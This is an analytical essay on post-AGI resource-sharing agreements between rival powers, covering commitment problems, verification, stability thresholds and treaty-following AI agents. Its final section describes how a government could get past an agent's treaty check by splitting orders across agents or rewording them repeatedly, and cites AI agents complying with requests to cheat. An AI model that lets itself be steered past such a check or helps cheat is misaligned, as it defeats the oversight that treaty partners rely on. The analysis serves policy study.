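# Self-enforcing agreements to share resources after AGI

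## What the agreements would share and why enforcement is the problem

A resource-sharing agreement is a bargain that rival states or companies make in advance about how to divide the resources that AGI makes available. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The resources include familiar ones, such as income and energy, and ones that nobody can yet use on any scale, such as most of the Sun's light or the material of other star systems. The idea comes from recent writing on AI, and most of the theory behind it comes from older work on war and arms control.

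The research organisation Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026). Neither government knows which country will lead in AI or how much the lead will be worth. They agree now to split future resources in fixed proportions, say half each, however much there is and whichever country gets ahead. They also install automated systems to monitor each other and enforce the terms.

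The bargain appeals to both sides because the alternative is so risky. Forethought assumes that without a deal, one of the two powers will gain a decisive lead (usually called a "decisive strategic advantage" in the literature), large enough to take nearly everything without any other party being able to stop or punish it. A government that fears ruin more than it values doubling an already enormous fortune should prefer a sure half to an even chance of everything or almost nothing. In Forethought's illustrative numbers, either side would accept a guaranteed amount just one-fiftieth the size of that half in place of the gamble.

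Forethought says that the two powers must make such deals "early or never", and compares them to insurance, which no one can buy for a house that lightning has already struck. When the two are near parity, each thinks it could win or lose a race for a decisive lead, so both have a risk to trade away. Once one of them has clearly won, it has nothing left to insure against and the other has little to offer. Forethought also argues that the expected joint gain shrinks with time whatever the starting odds, so the two sides lose by waiting even when one is already the favourite.

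Signing early also has a drawback, because the parties commit themselves before they know what they are dividing. Forethought therefore considers smaller deals, limited to certain kinds of resources or to those likely to be useful within about twenty years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them. But an expiry date brings back some of the original problem. Both parties know that whoever is stronger at renewal will get better terms, so they may spend the intervening years racing to be the stronger one.

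Nobody knows how long "early" will last. Forethought expects the uncertainty to resolve during an intelligence explosion, a burst of very rapid progress in AI. Diplomacy has so far produced little, and no written agreement to share resources is known. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that talks between the US and China on AI guardrails earlier in 2026 ended with nothing signed. In September the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the wording from both capitals. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent,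 said afterwards that the two men had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported his remarks and said that Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to chips that same week. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

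### The commitment problem

Suppose the two governments did sign. No court or police force stands above them, and one of them may later be strong enough to ignore its signature. The standard analysis of this problem comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen even though they destroy things, which means there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer. Let the disputed prize be worth 1, let country A win a war with probability *p*, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' losses from fighting. If the countries care only about their average result, any peaceful share for A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> leaves both better off than fighting. One of Fearon's explanations for why they might still fight is the commitment problem, in which a party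 cannot credibly make a promise today that it will have reason to break once it is stronger.

In his model of a rising power, the two countries divide a prize in every period and value each period slightly less than the one before. A's chance of winning a war is modest today and will be much higher from tomorrow on, so A will then demand as much as B would accept rather than fight. B can foresee this. A can offer B at most the whole of today's prize, and if B's expected loss of strength is large compared with its costs of fighting, that offer is too small to stop B from attacking before A grows stronger.

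In the extreme case, A has a decisive lead and is certain to win from tomorrow on. Suppose each period counts for nine tenths of the one before, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 10 today, and each side has an even chance of winning a war today. If B stays at peace, the best it can hope for is today's prize, worth 1, and nothing afterwards. If B fights now, its chance at the full 10 is worth 5, minus its losses from the fighting. So B fights unless those losses would exceed 4, or two fifths of everything at stake. A permanent even split would have given each country 5 without a war. Both would like that split, but they cannot have it because A's promise today does not limit what A can take tomorrow.

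Nobody in this model is greedy or dishonest, and each side understands the other's motives perfectly, so better diplomacy would not help much. The declining party strikes first, while it is still relatively strong, which makes an unenforceable agreement dangerous well before anyone holds a decisive lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

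Fearon's main historical example is the summer of 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to prevent an attack by promising restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon judges such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks this commitment problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself. The case is therefore decent evidence that the problem can contribute to war, but weak evidence that it is enough to cause one. However, a shift in power that gave one side a decisive lead would be far larger than the shift German leaders feared.

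The problem gets worse when the thing the parties divide is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, in large part because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Much of what a resource-sharing agreement would cover has this property. Compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, is valuable property that they also need to build stronger systems. Weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are also a source of strength, because anyone who has them and enough compute can run or retrain the model. A party that gives up its share of either also gives up some of its power to object later.

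### Why the usual penalties stop working

States keep many agreements without a world government because other countries would trust them less or impose sanctions if they broke them. An agreement is self-enforcing when the parties keep it without a higher authority to punish violations, because breaking it is impossible or would not benefit them.

Reputation and sanctions can enforce an agreement only while the offender still needs something from the others. Forethought argues that these penalties stop mattering to a power that can win a decisive lead by reneging. Such a power could produce what it used to buy, and it would have no reason to fear the distrust of countries that cannot act on it. The penalties keep some of their force if the other parties can still offset the lead by retaliating or catching up.

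Repeated dealing, another common source of cooperation, fails for a similar reason. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can commit to leaving the other alone. Expecting to meet many times makes no difference, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed and cannot retaliate.

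The same point can be written algebraically. Let *p*<sub>f</sub> be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, *p*<sub>s</sub> its chance if B does, and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> each side's losses from war. A will keep the peace only if its share is more than *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will keep it only if A's share is less than *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. When the advantage of going first, *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub>, is greater than the two sides' combined losses, no share satisfies both conditions. Many divisions would still be better for both sides than war, but none of them is self-enforcing. Fearon doubted that the advantage gets this large in real crises, and noted that the powers of 1914 had already lived at peace with the same weapons. That is less reassuring for AI, because the technology would keep changing during the agreement.

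In Fearon's model, a rising state may also gain by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to its rival, because this keeps it from becoming a target. In the old European balance of power, states that won territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. The proposals for AI try something similar by technical means, such as AI agents that refuse orders to breach a treaty or an enforcement force that the parties build together. Both require the parties to give up some freedom of action before they know which of them will want it back. Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether any of this would make a great-power deal last, though it is more hopeful than not.

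### Agreeing, verifying and enforcing

A resource-sharing agreement involves three separate tasks. The parties have to agree on shares, settling who gets what, from which resources and for how long. They have to verify conduct by checking whether each party is doing what it promised. They also have to enforce the terms by making a breach impossible or unprofitable. A satellite photograph of a secret data centre helps with verification, but if the data centre's owner already has a decisive lead, the other party can do nothing about the breach.

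Cold War nuclear treaties relied on different means for verification and enforcement. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and on-site inspections to verify compliance with the arsenal limits in SALT and START. The threat of retaliation did much to enforce those limits, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty preserved that threat by restricting each side's missile defences.

Verification has its own difficulty, which Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the transparency–security trade-off. A state can relieve others' fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors may learn too much. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why states so often refuse inspections and so seldom agree to limit their arms.

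In their model, one state can arm and the other monitors it. Deterring cheating requires a minimum level of openness, enough to give the monitoring state a good chance of catching violations. More openness also improves that state's prospects in a war or an arms race, and beyond some maximum it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Where openness gives away military secrets quickly, the minimum exceeds the maximum, and no inspection regime will suit both sides. This is a second commitment problem, because the monitoring state cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors find out.

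Coe and Vaynman trace the trade-off through three periods:

- **Iraq after the Gulf War.** Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime.
- **The years between the world wars.** Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure of Germany's inferiority. The most successful limits covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage.
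- **The Cold War.** Most agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor from outside. Deals with inspections came in the rare cases where both thought that the inspections would reveal little else.

These arms races make up almost 40 per cent of all global arming in the past two centuries, so the problem arose in major contests, though the trade-off may not explain all of that arming.

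In the model, a deal not to arm would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the response. The monitoring state would see a violation at once, and both sides would return to the contest they would have had without a deal, which both like less than the deal. This result does not remove the enforcement problem for a promise to hand over half the proceeds after winning, because a winner who breaks that promise does not go back to an open contest.

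The trade-off would be more or less severe for AI depending on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman expect trouble with things that are small, quick to produce or hard to tell from civilian goods, and with sites that hold other secrets. They think warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons. A large data centre is about as conspicuous as a warship, but the work its chips do is much harder to see from outside. An inspector who looked closely enough to check that work might also come near the weights and training methods that a rival would most like to copy. Forethought says a power might be able to secretly amass the key technologies for a decisive lead. It hopes advanced AI will make it possible to verify compliance without revealing compromising information, but an early deal would have to rely on such methods while they were still largely untested.

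## When keeping the agreement pays more than breaking it

The strength of enforcement a resource-sharing agreement needs depends on what a party gains by staying in and how likely it is to get away with leaving. The numbers in Forethought's small model of why rivals would sign such an agreement can also be used for a first estimate of when they would keep it.

### What the two sides gain by signing

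In the model, if the United States and China make no deal, exactly one of them gains a decisive lead. The United States wins with probability *p* and China with probability 1 − *p*. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Forethought assumes that each government values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. Making no deal therefore has an expected value of 4*p* for the United States and 4(1 − *p*) for China.

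A government should accept any guaranteed amount that is worth more to it than the gamble. For the United States the smallest such amount is 10<sup>4*p*</sup> units, and for China it is 10<sup>4(1−*p*)</sup>. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units once each side has its minimum:

surplus = 10,000 − 10<sup>4*p*</sup> − 10<sup>4(1−*p*)</sup>

| Chance that the US wins | US minimum | Chinese minimum | Surplus |
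| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal is possible whenever the outcome is uncertain, but if *p* is 99 per cent, the United States would insist on at least 91 per cent of everything. An even split suits both sides only if *p* is between about 7.5 and 92.5 per cent.

The surplus should shrink with time, on average, for two reasons. First, if two rational governments with the same information expected *p* to move in a particular direction, they would already have changed their estimate, so tomorrow's *p* will on average be the same as today's. Second, the surplus falls more when *p* moves away from one half than it rises when *p* moves back by the same amount. For example, if the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the surplus is 8,409. If tomorrow's news is equally likely to move that chance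 to 70 or to 90 per cent, the surplus will be either 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685.

That fall overstates the cost of a short delay. If the two sides will sign tomorrow whatever the news, they will still have all 10,000 units to divide, and waiting only makes the terms uncertain. In the example, if the terms always give each side its minimum plus half the surplus, signing today gives the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. Waiting is worth as much as a guaranteed 6,090 units or so to the United States and about 3,760 to China, so together they lose about 150. The United States, as the stronger side, would prefer to wait, but China can offer it a slightly better share to sign now and still do better than by waiting, much as Forethought suggests. The larger danger in delay is that one side wins before anyone has signed.

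### From signing to staying in

This section uses the numbers from Forethought's model in a separate calculation of when a government would keep an agreement. Forethought does not apply its model to that question.

Suppose two parties have agreed on an even split and one is considering breaking the agreement. If it succeeds, which happens with probability *q*, it gets 10,000 units. If it fails, the other party punishes it and leaves it with 1. Keeping the agreement gives it 5,000 units, worth 3.70 on the logarithmic scale, while breaking it is worth 4*q* on average. The party therefore does better by keeping the agreement as long as *q* is below 3.70/4, or about 92.5 per cent.

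A party that values every extra unit of resources equally compares the 5,000 units it gets by keeping the agreement with the roughly 10,000*q* it can expect from breaking it, where *q* is its chance of success. It will break the agreement once that chance passes about 50 per cent. If it values resources by their square root, as the parties do in a simpler example from Forethought, the limit is about 70 per cent. Enforcement that leaves a breaker with a 75 per cent chance of success would deter only a government whose limit is higher than that, and inspectors cannot measure a government's limit.

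Harsher punishment helps little. Cutting what a failed breaker keeps from 100 units to 1 raises the limit for a party with logarithmic values only from 85 to 92.5 per cent. No punishment deters a party with a decisive lead, because it is almost certain to succeed. Doubling its resources would add only 0.3 to the 3.7 it already has on the logarithmic scale, so the temptation is mild, but it has almost no risk of failure to weigh against the gain.

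Rivals may still be able to agree when each believes it is the favourite. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent, each will demand at least 1,585 units, which leaves about 6,830 to share. Their demands exceed the total only when each puts its own chance above 92.5 per cent. But with linear values, two sides that each claimed a 51 per cent chance would want about 10,200 units between them, which is more than the total.

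Over-confidence is more dangerous after the parties sign the agreement. Their shares are fixed by then, and the deal can fail because just one party overestimates its chances and breaks it.

### When breaking the deal risks catastrophe

So far, the side that breaks an agreement has risked only defeat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds the risk that the race after a breach ruins both sides. The paper is mainly about AI chips that enforce agreed rules, but the stability model in its appendix would apply to most bargains between two powers.

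They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. U(W) is the value of winning the race, measured against that. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, for example through loss of control over AI or a great-power war. P(W|D) is the probability that a party wins given that it was the first to defect. Both losing and catastrophe count as 0. Neither party gains by breaking the agreement as long as

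U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable value for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). The agreement then holds while P(W|D) is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, so a party would need odds of winning of about three to one for breaking it to make sense. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep a breaker's odds below that.

The value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. If states valued resources linearly, U(W) would be between 2 and 10, depending on how much the agreement gave them. If they cared little about gaining more than they already held, it would be near 1. The threshold is sensitive to this choice and drops to 0.56 if U(W) is 2. The figure for P(doom) is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie reason that the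 danger would be higher if states did not coordinate.

The even split in Forethought's model is a special case of the same inequality, with P(doom) at zero. On the logarithmic scale, winning everything is worth 1.08 times as much as the agreed half, and 1/1.08 is again 92.5 per cent. On the linear scale, it is worth twice as much, which gives 50 per cent. How sturdy an agreement is therefore depends mostly on U(W), and there is very little evidence about its value.

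If a party has a decisive lead, P(W|D) is 1, and the agreement holds only if

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

With U(W) at 1.5, a party would do better to keep the agreement only if breaking it carried more than a one in three chance of catastrophe. With U(W) at 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two. A party that valued resources linearly and had agreed to take a tenth of them would keep the agreement only if the chance were above 90 per cent.

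Aarne and Petrie give a different threshold, writing that cooperation is stable whatever the value of P(W|D) if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). This does not follow from their inequality. If U(W) = 10 and P(doom) = 0.2, their threshold implies that the agreement is stable, but a party that was sure to win the race would expect 10 × 0.8 = 8 from breaking it and only 1 from keeping it. The two thresholds are equal when U(W) is 2. Theirs is higher than necessary when U(W) is below 2 and too low when it is above 2. This error does not affect the 0.74 figure.

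In these models, then, only fear of catastrophe could restrain a party with a decisive lead, and progress in AI safety would weaken that fear. With U(W) at 1.5, a party certain of winning would keep the agreement if P(doom) were 40 per cent, since breaking it would be worth only 0.9. If its engineers then halved the risk, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.2, and the party would no longer keep it. Aarne and Petrie similarly acknowledge that a party almost sure to win could give up part of its advantage to proceed more carefully, until defection became attractive again. A party that had already won might not need to race at all.

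This decision depends on the risk that leaders perceive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that must each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Pausing becomes the better choice for both once each sees the cost of losing control as high enough compared with the prize. When the two are close to parity and see that cost as lower, both race. The paper cites open letters and opinion polls as signs that concern is rising. These are fair evidence of the present mood, but much weaker evidence of what a government would believe after its own laboratories had won and its own experts had told it that the system was safe.

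A very high risk of catastrophe can also undermine the agreement, because it makes retaliation too dangerous. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leader and a follower. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader can punish it only by restarting its own programme, which returns both to a race. In the scenario behind the model, a race from the start has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3 per cent for a completed three-year pause. At those odds the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause. Aarne and Petrie avoid this difficulty by assuming that a party always abandons the agreement when it detects a breach.

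### When the parties keep dealing with each other

The calculations above treat a breach as a single gamble, but many agreements last because the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. Fearon's gunslingers could not rely on this, since the first shot ended their dealings. The theory of repeated games gives an exact condition for when the prospect of future dealings can sustain an agreement.

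Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes, derives it for a party that will cooperate until the other side cheats and never again afterwards. Let *C* be what a party receives in each period while both keep the agreement. Let *D* be what it receives in the period when it alone breaks the agreement, and *P* what it receives in every later period, while the other side punishes it. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the next period counts compared with this one. Keeping the agreement for good is worth *C*/(1 − δ), and breaking it now is worth *D* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

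δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*)

Slantchev uses payoffs of 3 for breaking the agreement (*D*), 2 for keeping it (*C*) and 1 for punishment (*P*). With these payoffs, the agreement holds only if each party values the next period at least half as much as this one, which means a discount factor of at least one half.

A weaker punishment raises *P*, so the parties need more patience. At *P* = 1.5 the threshold is two thirds, and at *P* = 1.9 it is 0.91. When *P* reaches 2 the threshold is 1, which no party that discounts the future can meet. Repeated dealing therefore stops sustaining the agreement before a lead is fully decisive, once the worst punishment leaves the breaker as well off as the agreement did. If the loser cannot punish at all, the breaker goes on receiving 3 in every period. *P* then equals *D*, so the denominator is zero and the condition has no solution. More patience also makes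 breaking the agreement more attractive in this case, because a party that cares more about the future gains more from taking everything now. Forethought's conditions for letting two powers grow in step include the same requirement, that no single breach can be decisive.

The formula is optimistic in assuming that each party is sure the other means to cooperate. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres 2023) also gives the threshold for a party that sees only an even chance of this. With Slantchev's payoffs, which give a cheated party nothing, the threshold rises from one half to two thirds, and it approaches 1 as the loss from being cheated grows. In Andres's laboratory experiments, people cooperated less when they stood to lose more from being cheated, even if they could talk to each other first. A state that might lose everything by trusting its rival faces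 an extreme form of the same risk.

Cooperation can also break down if both sides know when their dealings will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both will cheat then. That leaves nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If two governments could predict when one of them would gain a decisive lead, that date would serve as their last round. Not knowing the date helps, because cheating might still be punished in a later round. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be another round, but if AI is advancing very fast, that chance may be low no matter how patient the governments are.

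An agreement also depends on how much time the leader has to respond to cheating, and Gan's model shows how that time can shrink even while everyone complies. The follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months of secret work to catch up with a paused leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the same secret project would take only 5.7 months. In Gan's example, both countries will pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, and the agreement becomes unsupportable after about nineteen months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost thirty-two months. The payoffs are illustrative and the agreement is a pause rather than a division of resources, so these dates are not forecasts for a real deal. But the same mechanism would apply to any agreement under which the means of breaking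 away keep improving.

In Gan's model, cheating is harder to deter when the countries are equal, because a secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once. No finite amount of monitoring deters cheating unless the cheat needs a lead of some months for it to be decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement never works at the baseline cost of monitoring, and if the cheat needs twelve months, it works for about a year. Near parity, which is the best time to sign an agreement in Forethought's model, is therefore one of the hardest times to police one in Gan's.

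Sharing the gains from AGI might reduce the pressure to cheat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI and finds that verification can calm the early stages but not the end, when a country that sees its rival close to finishing may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with a way to share the gains. A resource-sharing agreement would do that, but it can reassure the country that is behind only if that country believes the winner will share.

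### Doubts about the assumptions

Most of the optimism in Forethought's numbers comes from the logarithmic scale, which suits a government that mainly wants to avoid ruin but not one that wants to be stronger than its rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If governments valued Forethought's units in that way, a party would break an agreement to split resources evenly once its chance of success passed about 50 per cent, whatever the multiple. Moral ambition could have a similar effect. Forethought notes that people with impartial values may value resources more linearly, so a government set on remaking the world might be harder to bind than one that only wanted to be rich and safe.

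The argument for signing early also depends on both sides having the same information, but each government knows more about its own AI programme than about its rival's. A government that privately knows it is ahead has a reason to turn down an even split. If a government seems eager to sign, its rival may therefore take this as evidence that it is behind, and hold out for more.

Treating each state as a single decision-maker hides a further risk. Gan lists the lack of a joint model of laboratories and governments as a limitation of the work. The few people who control the most advanced AI might keep far more of the proceeds of a breach than they would receive from their country's agreed share. For them, U(W) could be well above 2 even if it were close to 1 for the country as a whole. Forethought points out that a government also cannot be sure how its own values and ways of making decisions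 will change. The people who decide whether to honour the agreement may therefore want quite different things from those who signed it.

### A test for each mechanism

Better estimates of these quantities would not change what enforcement has to achieve. It must make a breach unlikely to succeed, or costly even if it does, and it must go on doing so as the breaker grows stronger. There are three ways in which a party could escape a mechanism designed to do this:

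- It could remove the mechanism, by switching it off, tampering with it or ordering its own staff to ignore it.
- It could replace the mechanism, by leaving it alone and building a substitute that the mechanism does not cover, such as new chips or a new AI model without the agreed restrictions.
- It could outgrow the mechanism, by becoming so strong that whatever the mechanism can withhold or destroy no longer matters.

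A country can outgrow the others without breaching an agreement, which makes this risk easy to overlook. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the country leading in AI could gain a decisive lead through economic growth alone, without aggression or breaking international norms. If growth keeps accelerating after AGI, an early lead can widen until that country produces more than 99 per cent of the world's output, though only if it tries hard to pull ahead. One reason to doubt this is that technology spreads to other countries. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replies that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so they would be little help against a country advancing a hundred times faster than normal.

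The answer to each question depends on how far ahead the party is. It may be near parity, have a recoverable lead (one the others can still offset by retaliating or catching up), or have a decisive lead.

A recoverable lead may be hard to tell from a decisive one at the time. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow until it is decisive. By contrast, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of competition between two economies, finds that the spread of technology erodes an early lead in some simulations, while in others even a modest lead compounds into lasting dominance. It also finds that the follower's countermeasures work best while the gap is still small.

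When the parties are nearly equal in power, an imperfect enforcement mechanism can still be useful, because the other side can respond to a breach. If one party leads but the others could still catch up, the mechanism must at least delay that party long enough for them to respond if it breaks the agreement. If one party's lead is decisive, the others cannot respond effectively, so the agreement binds that party only if it cannot remove, replace or outgrow the mechanism.

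## AI agents trained to refuse treaty breaches

After AGI, AI agents would probably do much of a government's work. These are AI systems that act on their own to pursue a goal, for example by signing contracts or moving money. A government that wanted to keep more than its agreed share would need its agents' help. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that rival states use this dependence to bind themselves. Each state would deploy only treaty-following agents, which carry out its orders loyally but refuse any that would breach a named treaty. The hope is that this could make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable.

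The proposal extends law-following AI, an idea about domestic law that the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and others have proposed. A law-following AI obeys the person or organisation it works for but refuses to break the law for them. The case for it is strongest when the employer is a government. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that immunity rules and pardons already make it hard to punish officials who break the law. Human officials may still obey the law because they fear prison or disgrace, or because they have a conscience. An AI agent trained only to do what its employer wants would have none of these reasons.

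Such agents would also make promises between states harder to believe. If an agent breached a treaty because the breach would benefit its government, a rival could not tell whether anyone had ordered it and might assume the government had. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which people handed tasks to machines and found ways to make them cheat without saying exactly what to do. The machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. These experiments tested individuals rather than governments, but they suggest that replacing civil servants with ordinary AI agents would remove one existing check on cheating.

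### Two firms and a hidden dividend

O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 3* applies the idea to a small resource-sharing agreement. Two leading AI firms, X and Y, consider splitting the profits from AGI, on condition that both adopt minimum safety measures instead of racing. X worries that Y will build an agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second one that earns money in secret and posts cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money might never pass through Y's accounts, so X would struggle to claim its half even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts. Because of these risks, X rejects the deal.

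O'Keefe's remedy is a contract requiring that any agent either firm uses above a certain level of capability be law-following. The firms would tell these agents to assume that the agreement binds them, since the law might not otherwise treat an agent as bound by its employer's contract. They would also generally have their agents give the agreement full effect. A neutral inspector, sworn to confidentiality, could examine the agents and how each firm had developed them. In a dispute, neither firm could use AI that the other could not also use, so neither could win by having a better AI lawyer. Any ambiguity would be resolved in favour of constraining the agents and their owners more.

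O'Keefe thinks the result would "probably not be watertight", but would be much better than the same deal with lawless agents. The firms can also take disputes to court, whereas two states would have to rely far more on the agents themselves.

### How an agent would check an order

*Treaty-Following AI* sketches a check that an agent would run before accepting a goal or taking an action. The agent would do this in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many current models produce before they answer.

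Suppose that countries A and B have agreed to give each other half of the income that they, or any entities they control, earn from AGI. A's finance ministry orders an agent to route a new contract, worth $100 billion a year, through a trust that belongs to A's citizens. Officials appoint the trust's managers, but the state owns no part of it. The agent would go through the following steps:

1. It looks for a treaty issue. Setting up a trust is lawful, and so is signing a contract, so the agent has to notice that doing both would take $100 billion a year out of the shared pool.
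2. It finds the provision that the order might breach, which here is the clause on entities that A controls. "Control" could mean majority ownership, which would leave the trust out, or the practical power to direct it, which would bring the trust in.
3. It ranks these interpretations. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties tells interpreters to read a treaty's words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning and in the light of the treaty's purpose. Under the ownership reading, either country could empty the pool whenever it liked, so the agent ranks the other reading higher. Say it puts the chance that the order is a breach at 80 per cent.
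4. It compares that risk with the level the treaty permits, say 10 per cent.
5. It refuses, because 80 is more than 10. It might offer to sign the contract through the trust and count the income towards the pool.

Linna and Linna (2025), who studied what AI would need for judicial decisions, identify choosing the right rule and applying it to the facts as the hardest parts of legal reasoning. In this example, the agent could fail before it gets that far, because if it sees only the contract, it has no reason to look for a clause about trusts. The ministry could also ask one agent to set up the trust, another to sign the contract and a third to keep the books. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that each agent in such a team might find its own part lawful even when it can see that the whole is not.

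The ministry could also keep rewording the order, since small changes in wording can change a model's answer. If each version had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past the check, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of twenty would succeed. The article suggests that agents could save computing power by consulting a store of other agents' past reasoning. An agent could also use this store to check whether others had already refused earlier versions of the order.

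Even without tricks, the two countries' agents might read the treaty differently. Government lawyers often choose the defensible reading that best suits their government, and *Treaty-Following AI* argues that states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their own side's interests. If both countries' agents read "control" narrowly, the shared pool would shrink even though neither side had openly cheated. Three things would help: O'Keefe's rule that ambiguity counts in favour of constraint, a tribunal that ruled on hypothetical schemes in advance, or a treaty much longer than human officials could apply, with detailed clauses for individual sites. The treaty would also have to name the agents it covers, because a clever agent might otherwise conclude that a treaty between states does not bind software.

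### Refusing orders and making payments

The check begins with an order or a plan, but a government can break a sharing agreement without giving its agents either. Suppose A's agents earn the $100 billion honestly and record all of it. Half is due to B on 1 January, but no official tells the agents to pay, so they have nothing to refuse. Refusal suits treaties that forbid actions, such as cyberattacks on power grids, whereas a resource-sharing agreement requires someone to hand over resources. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that a treaty could compel actions as well as restrict them, but works out only the refusals in detail.

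Agents that enforced payment would have to treat a failure to pay as itself a breach. They would also need a standing instruction to pay, and control over the accounts that A's officials could not take back. If officials kept control of the money, the agents could still refuse any work that added to A's income until A paid what it owed. That would put real pressure on a country whose economy ran on AI, but it would also let the agents halt that economy over a disputed bill. Few governments would agree to this unless they trusted the agents' judgement a great deal. Control over accounts is also less useful for transferring land, power stations or machines, which stay with A until whoever physically holds them gives them up.

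A missed payment under a sharing agreement is easier to detect than a breach of a ban on secret research. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, a country would quickly notice if a regular transfer failed to arrive. But an undersized payment is harder to spot. If A owes B half of its $100 billion but reports only $60 billion, B receives $30 billion on time instead of $50 billion. The agents that keep A's books therefore matter as much as those that send the money.

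### How well AI applies legal rules

The best-known test of AI in international law took place in the 2025 Philip C. Jessup competition, a moot court in which student teams argue an invented case. ILSA, which runs the competition, reports in *From Bench Briefs to Bots* (2025) that two researchers used Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o to generate ten complete memorials (written pleadings), which judges marked anonymously. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that the scores ranged from average to superior, with some close to perfect. The judges liked the memorials' organisation and clarity but found their substantive legal analysis weaker.

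Because the judges marked the memorials anonymously, this is good evidence that AI could already write persuasive legal arguments. But each memorial argues for an assigned side, whereas a treaty-following agent has to reach a fair conclusion that its own government may dislike. An agent skilled at advocacy and inclined to please could make an excellent case for A's trust.

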